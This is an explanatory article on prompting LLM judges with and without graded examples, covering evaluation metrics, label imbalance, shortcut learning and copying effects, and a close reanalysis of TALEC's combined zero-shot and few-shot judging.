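# Combining zero-shot and few-shot prompts for LLM judges, and what happens when there are too many examples

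## LLM judges and the examples in their prompts

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the output of other models. Companies and researchers use LLM judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics mostly count the words that an output shares with a reference text. This works badly for summaries and customer-service replies, where two good answers may share almost no phrases.

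A general-purpose model becomes a judge through its prompt. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the procedure as

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the material being judged, C is the context around it (mainly the prompt template), and ⊕ joins the two into one text. P is the model, which continues that text piece by piece, and E is the resulting evaluation. A developer who cannot retrain the model can still rewrite C, for example by adding graded examples.

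The verdict can be a score, say from 1 to 10, a label, such as "refusal" or "no refusal", or a choice of the better of two answers, sometimes with the option of a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compares scores with choices. The number of pairs to judge grows with the square of the number of systems, so ten chatbots make 45 pairs. Scores avoid this growth, but they can miss small differences and tend to shift when someone changes the judge model. A judge can also rank a longer list in one go, a format that Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, call list-wise.

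*TALEC* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhao, 2024) describes a judge that ByteDance built for an automobile application. The judge labels each answer for faults such as untranslated text or repetition, and these labels determine the score. An answer gets 0 if it has any serious fault, 1 if it has only minor faults, and 2 if it has none.

### What goes into a judge prompt

A typical judge prompt opens with a role, goes on to the criteria and the output format, then gives the examples if there are any, and ends with the case. One of TALEC's faults is "refusal to answer". A prompt for it, modelled on TALEC's own but much shorter, could read like this:

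> You check the answers that a car-information service gives its customers.
>
> A refusal is an answer that declines or fails to meet a request that the service could have met. Refusals with a good reason do not count.
>
> Give your reasons first, then end with "Verdict: A" if the answer is a refusal, or "Verdict: B" if it is not.
>
> Question: May a car that meets only the older emission standard still drive in the city? Answer: Rules differ from place to place, so I cannot give a definite answer. Please ask your local authority.

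The third paragraph of the prompt sets the output format, which matters because a program usually has to extract the verdict. Gu and colleagues point out that "Response 1 is better" and "The better one is response 1" express the same choice, but a simple matching rule may catch only one of them. Requiring a fixed closing line solves most of this problem. If the format puts the reasons before the verdict, the model can also use them in reaching it.

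The definition leaves this particular case open. The answer does decline, but perhaps with good reason, since the rules may really differ. Two careful people could disagree about it. A developer who wants to settle such cases can put graded ones between the output format and the case:

> Question: What does "violent driving" mean? Answer: You did not ask anything specific, so I cannot help. Reasons: The answer must not evade the question. It claims that there is no question, although the customer wants a definition. Verdict: A
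>
> Question: What does it cost to insure a small car? Answer: That depends on your age and region, but most drivers pay between 400 and 900 euros a year. Reasons: The answer must not evade the question. It names what the price depends on and still gives a usable range. Verdict: B

The first of these examples is positive (it contains the fault) and closely follows one in TALEC. The second is negative and probably helps the judge more with the emissions case. It shows that "it depends" is fine when something useful follows, and nothing useful follows in the emissions answer. Explaining this distinction in the definition would take a clumsy sentence or two, and the next borderline case would need another.

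The examples also share features that nobody intended the model to learn. Both sets of reasons open with the same sentence and are two sentences long, and a model may well copy that format when it grades a case that needs longer analysis.

### Zero-shot, few-shot and many-shot

The first version of the prompt is zero-shot, meaning it has instructions and criteria but no examples. The second is few-shot, meaning it includes some examples. Both terms took on their present meaning with GPT-3, which *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced. The paper used "in-context learning" to describe how a model adjusts to a task using only the text in its prompt. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change, so nothing carries over to the next prompt. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, stresses that this definition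 leaves open whether the model learns something new or only recognises a pattern from its training.

Brown and colleagues considered zero-shot prompting the hardest setting, and in some cases "unfairly hard". They gave the example of a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, where even a human would have to guess which columns to include. Their few-shot prompts added examples to the written task description. The description and the examples each improved GPT-3's performance on one simple task, removing stray symbols from a word.

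A few-shot judge likewise normally keeps all the instructions of the zero-shot judge, so developers don't have to choose between instructions and examples. They need to know what the examples add to the instructions and what they take away from them.

"Few-shot" does not mean an exact number of examples. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 with GPT-3, because that was how many fit in its context window. For LLM judges, the term usually means between one and about twenty. Many-shot prompts contain dozens to thousands. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes many-shot prompts as having hundreds or thousands of examples, but its experiments use 50 to 200. Some of GPT-3's few-shot prompts would therefore count as many-shot today.

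The context window, the largest amount of text a model can handle in one request, limits how many examples fit in a prompt. It is measured in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives 100 tokens to about 75 English words as a rule of thumb. The window has to hold the prompt, the answer and any hidden reasoning the model writes before answering.

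The context window no longer stops developers from adding more short examples to a prompt. GPT-3's window was 2,048 tokens, enough for about five graded examples if each one, with its reasons, runs to 300 words, or about 400 tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for input, enough for about 2,300 such examples. The current Claude models all have windows of a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*.

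### How to measure a judge

Finding out whether examples helped requires comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones. Suppose humans read 20 answers and find 4 refusals. The judge flags 5 answers as refusals, including 3 of those 4.

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. The judge got 3 refusals and 14 ordinary answers right, so its accuracy is 17 out of 20, or 0.85. Precision is the share of its flags that were correct, 3 out of 5, or 0.6. Recall is the share of the real refusals that it found, 3 out of 4, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75), or 0.67. The harmonic mean stays low if either number is low, so a judge cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything.

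Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, corrected for chance. It is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same verdicts were assigned to the answers at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The human and the judge disagreed on 3 of 20 answers, so Dₒ is 0.15. Of their 40 verdicts, 9 were "refusal" and 31 were "no refusal". Dₑ is the probability that two of these verdicts drawn at random differ, which is 2 × 9 × 31 / (40 × 39), or 0.358. Alpha is then 1 − 0.15/0.358, about 0.58. Alpha also works with more than two raters, missing data and ordered scales.

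The reason for having so many measures becomes clear next to a useless judge that never flags anything:

| Measure | Judge with 5 flags, 3 correct | Judge that never flags |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.60 | undefined |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.58 | −0.08 |

Accuracy hardly separates the two, because refusals are rare. The same thing happens in real data, where one version of the TALEC judge reached an accuracy of 0.964 on the refusal label in a sentiment task but an F1 of only 0.5, with a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.33. Those figures fit a test set of 111 answers in which the judge caught both real refusals and raised four false alarms. With two positive cases, a single changed verdict would move the F1 a lot, so when a new prompt appears to greatly change the score on a rare fault, the difference may come from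 only a few verdicts.

Scores need a different measure, such as Spearman's correlation, which measures how closely the judge's ranking of the answers matches the humans'. Suppose the judge ranks four answers in the same order as the humans, except that it swaps the best two. The differences in rank, d, are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 2. Without ties, the correlation for n answers is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. A scale with only three values, like TALEC's, produces many ties. Tied answers share their average rank, and the correlation is calculated from those averages. Spearman's correlation doesn't detect a constant error, so a judge that gives every answer ten points more than the humans do still gets a perfect 1.

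### A judge that repeats itself can still be wrong

All these measures can also compare a judge's verdicts from two runs on the same cases, which shows how consistent it is. Its agreement is measured against human verdicts instead. People easily mistake consistency for agreement because consistency is much easier to measure.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%, but their Spearman correlations with the average of nine human raters were only 0.258 and 0.303. Disagreement among the raters is unlikely to explain this, because their scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average. Both judges also scored too high, LLaMA by 23 points. The judges were models from 2024 grading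 the output of a tiny GPT-2, so I would not assume these numbers hold for the strongest judges of 2026.

Some judges are less consistent than that. *Rating Roulette* (2025) computed Krippendorff's alpha over three runs of the same judge on the MT-Bench questions and got 0.265 for Llama 3.1 and 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1, where 0.8 is the usual threshold for good agreement. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge with some randomness in its output repeated its own verdict 86% of the time, while different judge models agreed with each other 76% of the time. Averaging over many runs removes the randomness but not a systematic preference, such as favoring whichever answer comes first.

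Adding examples to the prompt can make an LLM judge more consistent. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of similar answers in both orders and measured how often it gave the same verdict. Including three example judgments in the prompt raised that share from 65.0% to 77.5%. They warned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy" and that the examples might introduce new biases, and they kept the zero-shot prompt as their default.

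### Human disagreement as a limit

A judge's agreement with humans is limited because humans disagree with each other. If one in ten labels in a yes-or-no test set is wrong, a flawless judge scores 90%. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that individual annotators also depart from the majority label, so even a human would fall short of a perfect score, by an amount that depends on the task. Across their 20 datasets, alpha among the human annotators ranged from 0.01, for preferences between synthetic voices, to 0.90. They advise against testing a model as a replacement for human annotators where human alpha is below 0.2, because there is too little shared judgment to preserve.

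A judge's rate of agreement with humans therefore means little unless we also know how often humans agree with each other. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software specifications, two human reviewers agreed on 89.6% of the criteria they checked. A single LLM judgment agreed with a human on 89.9%, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. On the criteria where both humans agreed, the majority of nine LLM judgments matched them 95.8% of the time, so much of the remaining disagreement was on criteria where the humans also disagreed.

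Before any quality checks, TALEC's annotators had a Spearman correlation with one another of 0.91 on sentiment analysis but only 0.65 on questions of automobile knowledge. ByteDance then cleaned up the labels with double reviews and spot checks. A judge can agree with labels cleaned this way more closely than the annotators first agreed with each other, so human agreement is a useful comparison but not a strict upper limit.

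A developer can use these measures to investigate three questions. The first is whether to put instructions and examples together in a single call, or to get one judgment without examples and one with them, then reconcile the two. The second is how much a long set of examples adds to the cost, and whether it makes the judge follow its instructions less closely. The three examples that Zheng and colleagues added already made each call four times as expensive. The third is how many examples it takes before adding another stops helping or makes the judgments worse.

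## What a judge learns from examples and what it copies

These questions all depend on what an example does in the prompt. At the least, it shows the judge which verdicts it can give and how to write them, though the instructions usually do this already.

Examples help more when a criterion has a vague boundary. Zhang and colleagues describe the TALEC fault "stiffness" as a lack of "anthropomorphic expression", which leaves open how formal an answer about tyre pressure may be. Two graded answers, one barely acceptable and one slightly too stiff, make the limit much clearer. Numerical scores have the same problem, because a judge that has never seen an answer scored 6 out of 10 has little basis for giving that score.

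Examples can also teach a judge house rules, the conventions of one company that a general-purpose model can't be expected to follow. In TALEC, an external link is a serious fault that sets the score to 0, as a factual error does, although many other graders would welcome a link to a source. That rule can be stated in one sentence, but it is harder to state which refusals are justified. If the company's staff have decided this case by case, their past decisions may be the best available statement of the rule.

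### Does a model learn the task or only recognise it?

Models may learn less from graded examples than people would. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 16 examples per task, for tasks such as sentiment analysis and hate speech detection, to language models up to the size of GPT-3. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones, performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, and the models mostly still did better than without examples.

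Other changes to the examples hurt performance more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with random sentences from elsewhere, most of the models they tested lost between 3 and 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label. The examples apparently helped mainly by showing the kind of text to expect and the labels to choose from.

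By default, these prompts contained only pairs of inputs and labels. In a judge prompt, the instructions already supply much of what these models took from the examples. The examples can still show how a particular answer is linked to its verdict, but the models of 2022 made the least use of that link.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes two ways a model could use examples in a prompt. In task recognition, the model uses the examples to identify a task it already knows from training, such as when it sees film reviews labeled "positive" and "negative". In task learning, it learns a new rule from the examples themselves. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) assumed that a model's training text is a mixture of many hidden tasks, and proved that examples in a prompt can then efficiently get the model to do one of them.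 In their analysis, the model mostly identifies the task and learns little that is new.

Researchers can separate the two processes by flipping the labels, so that every positive review in the examples says "negative". A model that only recognises the task will keep answering in the usual way. Results from 2025 point in different directions:

- *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. With "yes" and "no" swapped, models that had only the examples in the prompt to go on did badly.
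- In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the models learned flipped versions of one group of tasks, and they improved as the number of examples grew.
- In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model did learn to flip the labels of financial news, but it needed far more examples than it took to adopt a persona.

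Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Illusion or Algorithm?* that in-context learning does more than recall memorised training text, but is not a general algorithm that works on any symbols.

This probably means that examples work best for a judge when the house rule is close to the label's ordinary meaning. Most models already recognize refusals well, and a few examples can adjust how they apply the label. A rule that contradicts the ordinary meaning, like the one about links, should also be in the instructions, because a few examples may not be enough to override what the model learned in training.

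### The pull of the most frequent label

The random labels in the 2022 experiments still included every possible answer. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) instead gave models eight examples that all carried the same label, then tested them on cases where the correct answer was the missing label. Six base models, which had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, got at most 12% of these cases right, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples were balanced. One of them, Qwen3-8B, scored 42% when seven of the eight examples shared a label and 0% when all eight did.

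Liu also found that the middle layers of a small Llama model favoured the correct answer almost every time, but the upper layers then replaced it with the label from the examples. In another test, the examples had nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex". Four models put between 42% and 67% of their probability on these words and less than 0.2% on the right answer, as if the labels in the examples were the only answers allowed.

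These were small models, and the effect shrank in one instruction-tuned model when the prompt used its normal chat format. Still, a developer who collects cases of a fault can easily end up with only positive examples. TALEC avoids this by giving each label several positive and several negative examples.

A milder imbalance can also distort a judge. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had Llama-3.1-8B accept or reject answers to questions about videos. They kept the answers the same and changed only the four examples in the judge's prompt. On two datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, they compared the share of answers that the judge accepted with the share that humans accepted:

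| Accepted and rejected examples | Judge, NExT-QA | Humans, NExT-QA | Judge, MSVD-QA | Humans, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 58.0% | 56.5% | 64.0% | 63.5% |
| 2 and 2 (two sets) | 55.0% and 55.5% | 56.5% | 61.5% and 66.0% | 63.5% |
| 3 and 1 | 86.0% | 56.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |

When most of its examples were accepted answers, the judge became much too lenient. On NExT-QA it wrongly accepted 66 of 200 answers and wrongly rejected only 7. Mostly rejected examples had no such effect. Ahmad and colleagues suspect that the judge was already biased towards accepting, so the lenient examples reinforced that bias while the strict ones had to overcome it, but they didn't measure this directly. They also tested only one lenient set of examples, and it had a different mix of question types from the other sets.

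Balanced examples don't make a judge reliable either. Chance-corrected agreement between this judge and the humans stayed between 0.17 and 0.36, compared with about 0.69 between the two human annotators.

A single example can show only one label, so a prompt with one example can't balance the labels. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested models with one example on natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. An example in which the sentence followed gave the best results in most cases, although the label made no significant difference for one model.

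The order of the examples also matters. Ahmad and colleagues cite earlier research in which reordering the same examples changed accuracy by up to 30 points. Models also tend to give extra weight to whatever comes last, so a prompt that lists all its positive examples first, then all its negative ones, may tilt the judge towards "no fault". Mixing the positive and negative examples is an easy way to reduce this risk.

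### Shortcuts

A judge can learn a wrong rule from examples that happen to fit it. TALEC's example of a refusal quotes an answer that begins "I regret to inform you". If all the refusals in a prompt began like this and none of the good answers did, a judge might learn to flag apologies.

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, produced this kind of mistake on purpose. They added the meaningless sentence "This is a shortcut." to the examples with one label, and then to test cases whose correct label was the other one. The largest model, OPT-13B, classified 96% of film reviews correctly with normal examples, but its accuracy fell by 34 points when the sentence was added. The sentence made little difference when it appeared only in the examples, so it hadn't simply confused the model.

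The trigger worked even when only one of eight examples contained it, and it worked best at the end of the text. A writing style, such as Shakespearean English, could also serve as a trigger. Style is the more realistic danger for a judge, since the bad answers in a set of examples often come from the same weak model and sound alike. Tang and colleagues tested models that are now very old, but the larger ones were more prone to the shortcut than the smaller ones, so there is little reason to assume that size alone prevents it.

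*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used ordinary examples and put the shortcuts in the test cases. The main task was again natural-language inference. One test set exploited the assumption that a sentence implies every complete clause inside it. A careless reader might conclude from "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" that the student waited. The few-shot prompts added three random examples from a standard dataset to the zero-shot prompt.

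On the cases where the second sentence did not follow, GPT-3.5's accuracy collapsed from 40.2% to 9.3%, while GPT-4's rose from 80.0% to 92.0%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that few-shot prompts generally do worse than zero-shot prompts on such data, perhaps because models pick up biases from the examples. The other half of the same test set, where the second sentence did follow, suggests a different reading:

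| Model | Follows, zero-shot → few-shot | Does not follow, zero-shot → few-shot | Mean of both halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.5 → 96.7 | 40.2 → 9.3 | 53.9 → 53.0 |
| GPT-4 | 96.7 → 94.0 | 80.0 → 92.0 | 88.4 → 93.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 77.9 → 95.8 | 47.2 → 30.4 | 62.6 → 63.1 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 77.8 → 99.6 | 34.9 → 1.6 | 56.4 → 50.6 |

GPT-3.5 lost about as much on one half as it gained on the other. The examples hardly changed how well it distinguished the two kinds of case, but they made it answer "follows" far more often. This looks more like the label drift in the video judge than a new shortcut. The mean for this test set rose for five of the eight models and fell for three.

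GPT-4's gain also depended on the rest of the prompt. When the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis, as most judge prompts do, adding examples lowered its accuracy from 94.0% to 88.0% on the cases that did not follow.

### Copied answers and copied reasons

A model can also copy its answer from an example. *CME-SpectrumBench* (Wong, Tennyson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can read physical quantities off data from condensed matter experiments. Almost every question came with three solved examples. In preliminary tests, models sometimes "regurgitated answers of examples" instead of analysing the new data. Wong and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but in response they made sure that no example had the same answer as the question.

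A judge's developer can't take that precaution, because with only two possible verdicts, the correct one will nearly always appear in the examples. A judge that copied a verdict would often be right by chance, so copying is much harder to notice in a judge than in a physics benchmark.

Similar wording seems to make copying more likely. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a model that had to arrange the digits 1 to 8 into a number divisible by 22. The example in its prompt used the same digits for a different purpose, splitting them into two groups with sums of around 18. The model copied this step and ignored what divisibility by 22 requires. A judge could make the same mistake when an example and the case it is judging are about the same car but involve different faults.

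Models can also imitate the reasons given in examples. In *No Need for Explanations* (2025), models that saw written explanations in their prompts produced explanations with a similarity of 0.152 to them, measured by shared word pairs. The similarity was 0.086 for models that saw no explanations. The models that saw explanations also did worse on the tasks than models that saw the same kind of material without them, possibly because they followed the pattern too closely.

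Newer models that reason at length before they answer still copy a lot. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured the share of three-token sequences in their reasoning that came from the prompt. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, it ranged from 20.0% for a Claude model to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. At 64,000 tokens, the Claude model reached 29.7% and Qwen-3.5-Plus reached 70.8%. Some of this copying is harmless, since a judge has to quote the answer it is grading. But copying increased with prompt length in all seven models, and adding examples makes prompts longer.

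### Other items in the prompt

Even prompt text that contains no verdict can shift a judge's scores. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six judges rate the same answers twice, once alone and once next to the opinions of six other respondents. On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B tended to rate an answer higher when all the opinions were correct and lower when they were all wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite, and Qwen2.5-7B's ratings hardly changed.

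Labels can also affect a judge's verdicts. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o compared pairs of texts with invented dates attached. It favoured texts dated 2025 over texts dated 1950, and swapping the dates changed 16% of its verdicts on one dataset, compared with 4% of Gemini's.

Neither experiment used graded examples, so the size of these effects may be different for judges that are given them. But models reacted in opposite ways in the first experiment, so an excellent example might make an average answer look worse to one model and better to another. A developer who replaces the model behind a judge would therefore have to check the new model against human verdicts again.

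### How TALEC builds its examples

Zhang and colleagues treat the judge like a new human annotator, who needs practice on real cases and regular quality checks. All their material comes from the automobile industry and covers four tasks:

- **Sentiment analysis:** identify the sentiment of a comment and explain the choice.
- **Knowledge questions:** answer a question about cars without any reference material.
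- **Search questions:** answer a question using search results.
- **Title generation:** write a title and subtitle for an article under detailed requirements.

The judge checks for ten faults, seven or eight of them in each task. Six are serious: missed requirements, incorrect or unrelated content, refusal, untranslated text, garbled text, and external links. The other four, stiffness, repetition, an unclear subject, and incompleteness, are minor. The earlier rule turns these labels into a score of 0, 1, or 2. The judges were several versions of GPT-4 from 2023 and early 2024, chosen according to prompt length, and each call checked only one label. Ordinary code counted the words because the models couldn't count them accurately.

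The developers split their data into "train", "eval" and "test" sets, as they would to train a model, but they didn't change any weights. They picked typical cases from the "train" data "by feeling", wrote down what was wrong with each, and put them into the prompt. They then ran the judge on the "eval" data, added, removed or rewrote examples, and repeated this until the results improved. They used the "test" data last. Keeping it separate is important because rewriting examples until the "eval" score goes up partly fits them to the "eval" cases.

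During this work, Zhang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 imitated the style of the examples as well as following their content. This could defeat the purpose of asking for reasons before the verdict, because every word the judge writes depends on the ones before it. Suppose the reasons in every negative example start with "Although the answer is cautious", while those in the positive examples start with "The answer declines". Once the judge has written "Although", the pattern in its prompt points only to a negative verdict, and the rest of its reasons justify that verdict instead of helping the judge reach one.

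Their remedy was to give positive and negative examples the same structure, especially in the first half, and to keep words like "but" and "however" out of the opening. The judge will still imitate this structure, but the opening no longer reveals the verdict, so the judge can analyze the actual answer before giving one.

### Testing the format

To test the remedy, Zhang and colleagues compared examples in arbitrary formats with examples in a uniform format. Neither version had the judge repeat the criteria, which is another part of TALEC's method. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the judge's scores and human scores on the test data. The number of answers in each set can be calculated from the reported accuracies.

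| Task | Answers | Arbitrary formats | Uniform format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 111 | 0.9515 | 0.9658 |
| Knowledge questions | 137 | 0.5459 | 0.4823 |
| Search questions | 121 | 0.8140 | 0.8380 |
| Title generation | 231 | 0.5729 | 0.6815 |

The paper's text claims that the uniform format did better on all tasks, but it did worse on knowledge questions, both here and on the "eval" data. The gains were small on sentiment analysis and search questions, and large only on title generation.

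In title generation, the judge's results changed by far the most on one label, "not meeting the requirements". The judge got this label wrong for 89 of the 231 titles with arbitrary formats, and for only 32 with the uniform format. However, somebody probably revised the human labels between the two runs, because the reported precision and recall fit 142 faulty titles in the first run and 164 in the second. If the revision changed only 22 labels, it can explain at most 22 of the 57 errors that disappeared, and most of the improvement is real. A larger revision could explain more.

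With 137 answers, the drop on knowledge questions is small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless trace the judge's trouble with this task to the label "incorrect answer". A refusal often shows in the first sentence, as it does in their example, but a factual error can be anywhere in a long answer. An example with an error in the second sentence doesn't help the judge find one in the ninth sentence of the next answer, and a rigid format might even discourage it from looking further.

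They present this as a guess, and the format test doesn't support the part about rigid formats. The F1 for "incorrect answer" was 0.298 with arbitrary formats and 0.293 with the uniform one, and on the "eval" data it rose slightly with the uniform format. The judge's mistakes don't fit the guess well either. A judge that couldn't locate errors should mainly miss them, but with uniform examples this one mainly raised false alarms. It flagged 30 answers as incorrect, of which only 6 were, and it missed 5 incorrect answers.

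A lack of knowledge may be the simpler explanation. A graded example about one car's engine doesn't contain the facts about another car's brakes. In Guerra and colleagues' study, judges rated answers known to be correct 4 or 5 out of 5 only 73.3% of the time, compared with 97.5% when the prompt included the correct answer for comparison. For factual errors, a reference answer may therefore help a judge more than another example would.

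## Judging with examples, without them, and then a third time

A uniform format limits the damage from copying, but the judge still copies. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a judgment that no example could have influenced. For each label, their combined judging takes three calls:

1. The judge gets the definition of the fault and the case, without examples, and writes its reasons and a verdict.
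2. In a separate call, the judge gets the same definition and case together with the graded examples, and again writes reasons and a verdict.
3. A final call contains the system prompt, the examples and both earlier answers. The judge decides the case again, and only this verdict counts.

In the few-shot judgment, the judge can apply the house rules shown in the examples, but it may copy their format and skip something important. In the zero-shot judgment, it has no format to copy, but it must rely on the written definition alone. If the two judgments contain different errors, the final call can use the correct parts of each.

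*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "meta-judge" for a model that checks another judge's evaluation. The model in TALEC's final call is only partly a meta-judge, because it is also given the examples and could judge the case from scratch.

### One case through three calls

Suppose the label is "incomplete answer", and a customer has asked a question in three parts:

> Question: How often should I change the brake fluid, can I do it myself, and what does it cost? Answer: Change it every two years. Leave the job to a workshop, because air in the brake lines is dangerous.

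The company accepts a referral to a workshop as a full answer when the work concerns the brakes, and one of the examples shows this. All the examples happen to involve questions with two parts. The zero-shot judge might write:

> The answer gives the interval. It does not explain how to do the job at home, and it names no price. Verdict: A

Verdict A means that the fault is present. The few-shot judge might write:

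> The answer must address every part of the question. It gives the interval, and it refers the customer to a workshop, which is enough for work on brakes. Verdict: B

The zero-shot judge reached the right verdict, but one of its two objections goes against the house rule. The few-shot judge applied the rule, then stopped after two parts, as its examples do. With both answers in its prompt, the final call could produce this:

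> The answer must address every part of the question. The referral to a workshop is enough, as in the examples, but the price is missing. Verdict: A

If the customer had not asked about the price, the zero-shot verdict would still have been A, but the few-shot verdict would have been right. The two verdicts are the same in both situations, so the final call can only tell the situations apart by checking the judges' reasons against the case.

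### The results

The table shows the Spearman correlation with human scores for the few-shot judge alone and for combined judging. The few-shot judge here uses the uniform format and repeats the definition before each verdict.

| Task | Few-shot, test | Combined, test | Few-shot, eval | Combined, eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | 0.5063 | 0.7089 | 0.4945 | 0.8597 |
| Search questions | 0.8487 | 0.9438 | 0.8263 | 0.8574 |
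| Title generation | 0.9006 | 0.9206 | 0.9207 | 0.9150 |
| Sentiment analysis | 0.9693 | 0.9485 | 0.9579 | 0.9536 |

Combined judging slightly lowered the scores for sentiment analysis on the test data, and for both sentiment analysis and title generation on the "eval" data, although the paper claims that it improves the scores on all tasks. The gain on knowledge questions is much larger than any of these losses. It accounts for about two thirds of the net improvement on the test data and lifts the judge above the annotators' initial agreement of 0.65.

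Zhang and colleagues single out the label "incorrect answer", where the few-shot judge had done badly. They published accuracy, precision and recall, and only one set of counts for the 137 test answers fits all three. A recall of 0.4545 is 5 out of 11, so 11 answers were really incorrect and the few-shot judge found 5 of them. A precision of 0.1667 means that those 5 were a sixth of its flags, so it flagged 30 answers. That makes 25 false alarms and 6 missed errors, and 106 correct verdicts out of 137 give the published accuracy of 0.7737. The same steps work for the combined judge:

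| "Incorrect answer", 137 test answers | Few-shot | Combined | Judge that never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 30 | 16 | 0 |
| Correct flags | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| False alarms | 25 | 9 | 0 |
| Missed errors | 6 | 4 | 11 |
| Accuracy | 0.774 | 0.905 | 0.920 |
| F1 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0 |

F1 is a better measure than accuracy here, because a judge that never flagged anything would have had higher accuracy than either real judge. F1 roughly doubled, mostly because the combined judge raised fewer false alarms. It found only two more of the real errors.

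The improvement is unlikely to be luck. The few-shot judge made 31 mistakes and the combined judge made 13. In the least favourable case, none of these mistakes overlap, so the extra calls would have fixed 31 verdicts and spoiled 13. If fixing and spoiling were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in a hundred times.

### Where the gains and losses came from

On knowledge questions, combined judging helped even more with the label "incomplete answer". Of 65 incomplete answers, the few-shot judge found 30 and the combined judge 57, while false alarms rose only from 1 to 3. On search questions, the few-shot judge found 4 of 15 incomplete answers and the combined judge found all 15. These results fit the rationale, because a judge that follows the pattern of its examples could easily overlook a missing part, like the price in the invented case.

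The opposite happened in sentiment analysis, where false alarms for "refusal" rose from 2 to 6 and those for "not meeting the requirements" rose from 6 to 11. Both faults are serious, so a false alarm for either can reduce a good answer's score to 0.

On the test data, the combined judge found all 66 titles with incorrect content and raised only one false alarm, but on the "eval" data it raised 29 false alarms for the same label. The few-shot judge raised similar numbers on both sets, 5 and 4, so the titles don't seem to explain the difference. Perhaps the two runs used different model versions, or somebody revised the human labels in between, as probably happened in TALEC's format test. Either way, the near-perfect test result for this label deserves some suspicion. It also had little effect on the overall scores, because 164 of the 231 titles already deserved a 0 for failing the requirements.

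### When a second look pays

A simple calculation helps explain why the same procedure improved one task and harmed another. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, derive it for yes-or-no decisions. Let a be the share of first verdicts that are right. A later call reverses wrong verdicts at rate b and right verdicts at rate h. It then fixes (1 − a)b of all cases and spoils ah of them, so accuracy rises only if

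b/h > a/(1 − a)

For "incorrect answer" on knowledge questions, the few-shot judge was right 106 times and wrong 31 times. To improve on those results, the final call had to reverse wrong verdicts at more than 3.4 times the rate at which it reversed right ones. For "refusal" in sentiment analysis, the few-shot judge was right 109 times and wrong twice, so the rate had to be more than 54.5 times as high. The final call was therefore far more likely to do harm there, and it made four more errors than the few-shot judge.

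*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) found a similar pattern when six models reviewed their own verdicts. Each model received its original task and its full first answer, with an instruction to correct any errors. Nearly all combinations of model and prompt got worse. The small Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B lost the most, while GPT-4o lost about 0.01 of F1 on average. GPT-4o had reached an F1 of up to 0.96 on the first pass, so it had few mistakes to correct. The models had no independent second judgment to compare with the first, so the result is better evidence about self-review than about TALEC's design.

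The strength of the first answers also mattered in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), where models debated exam and legal questions and a strong judge model then picked the answer. This helped most when the debaters were small models and less when they were stronger.

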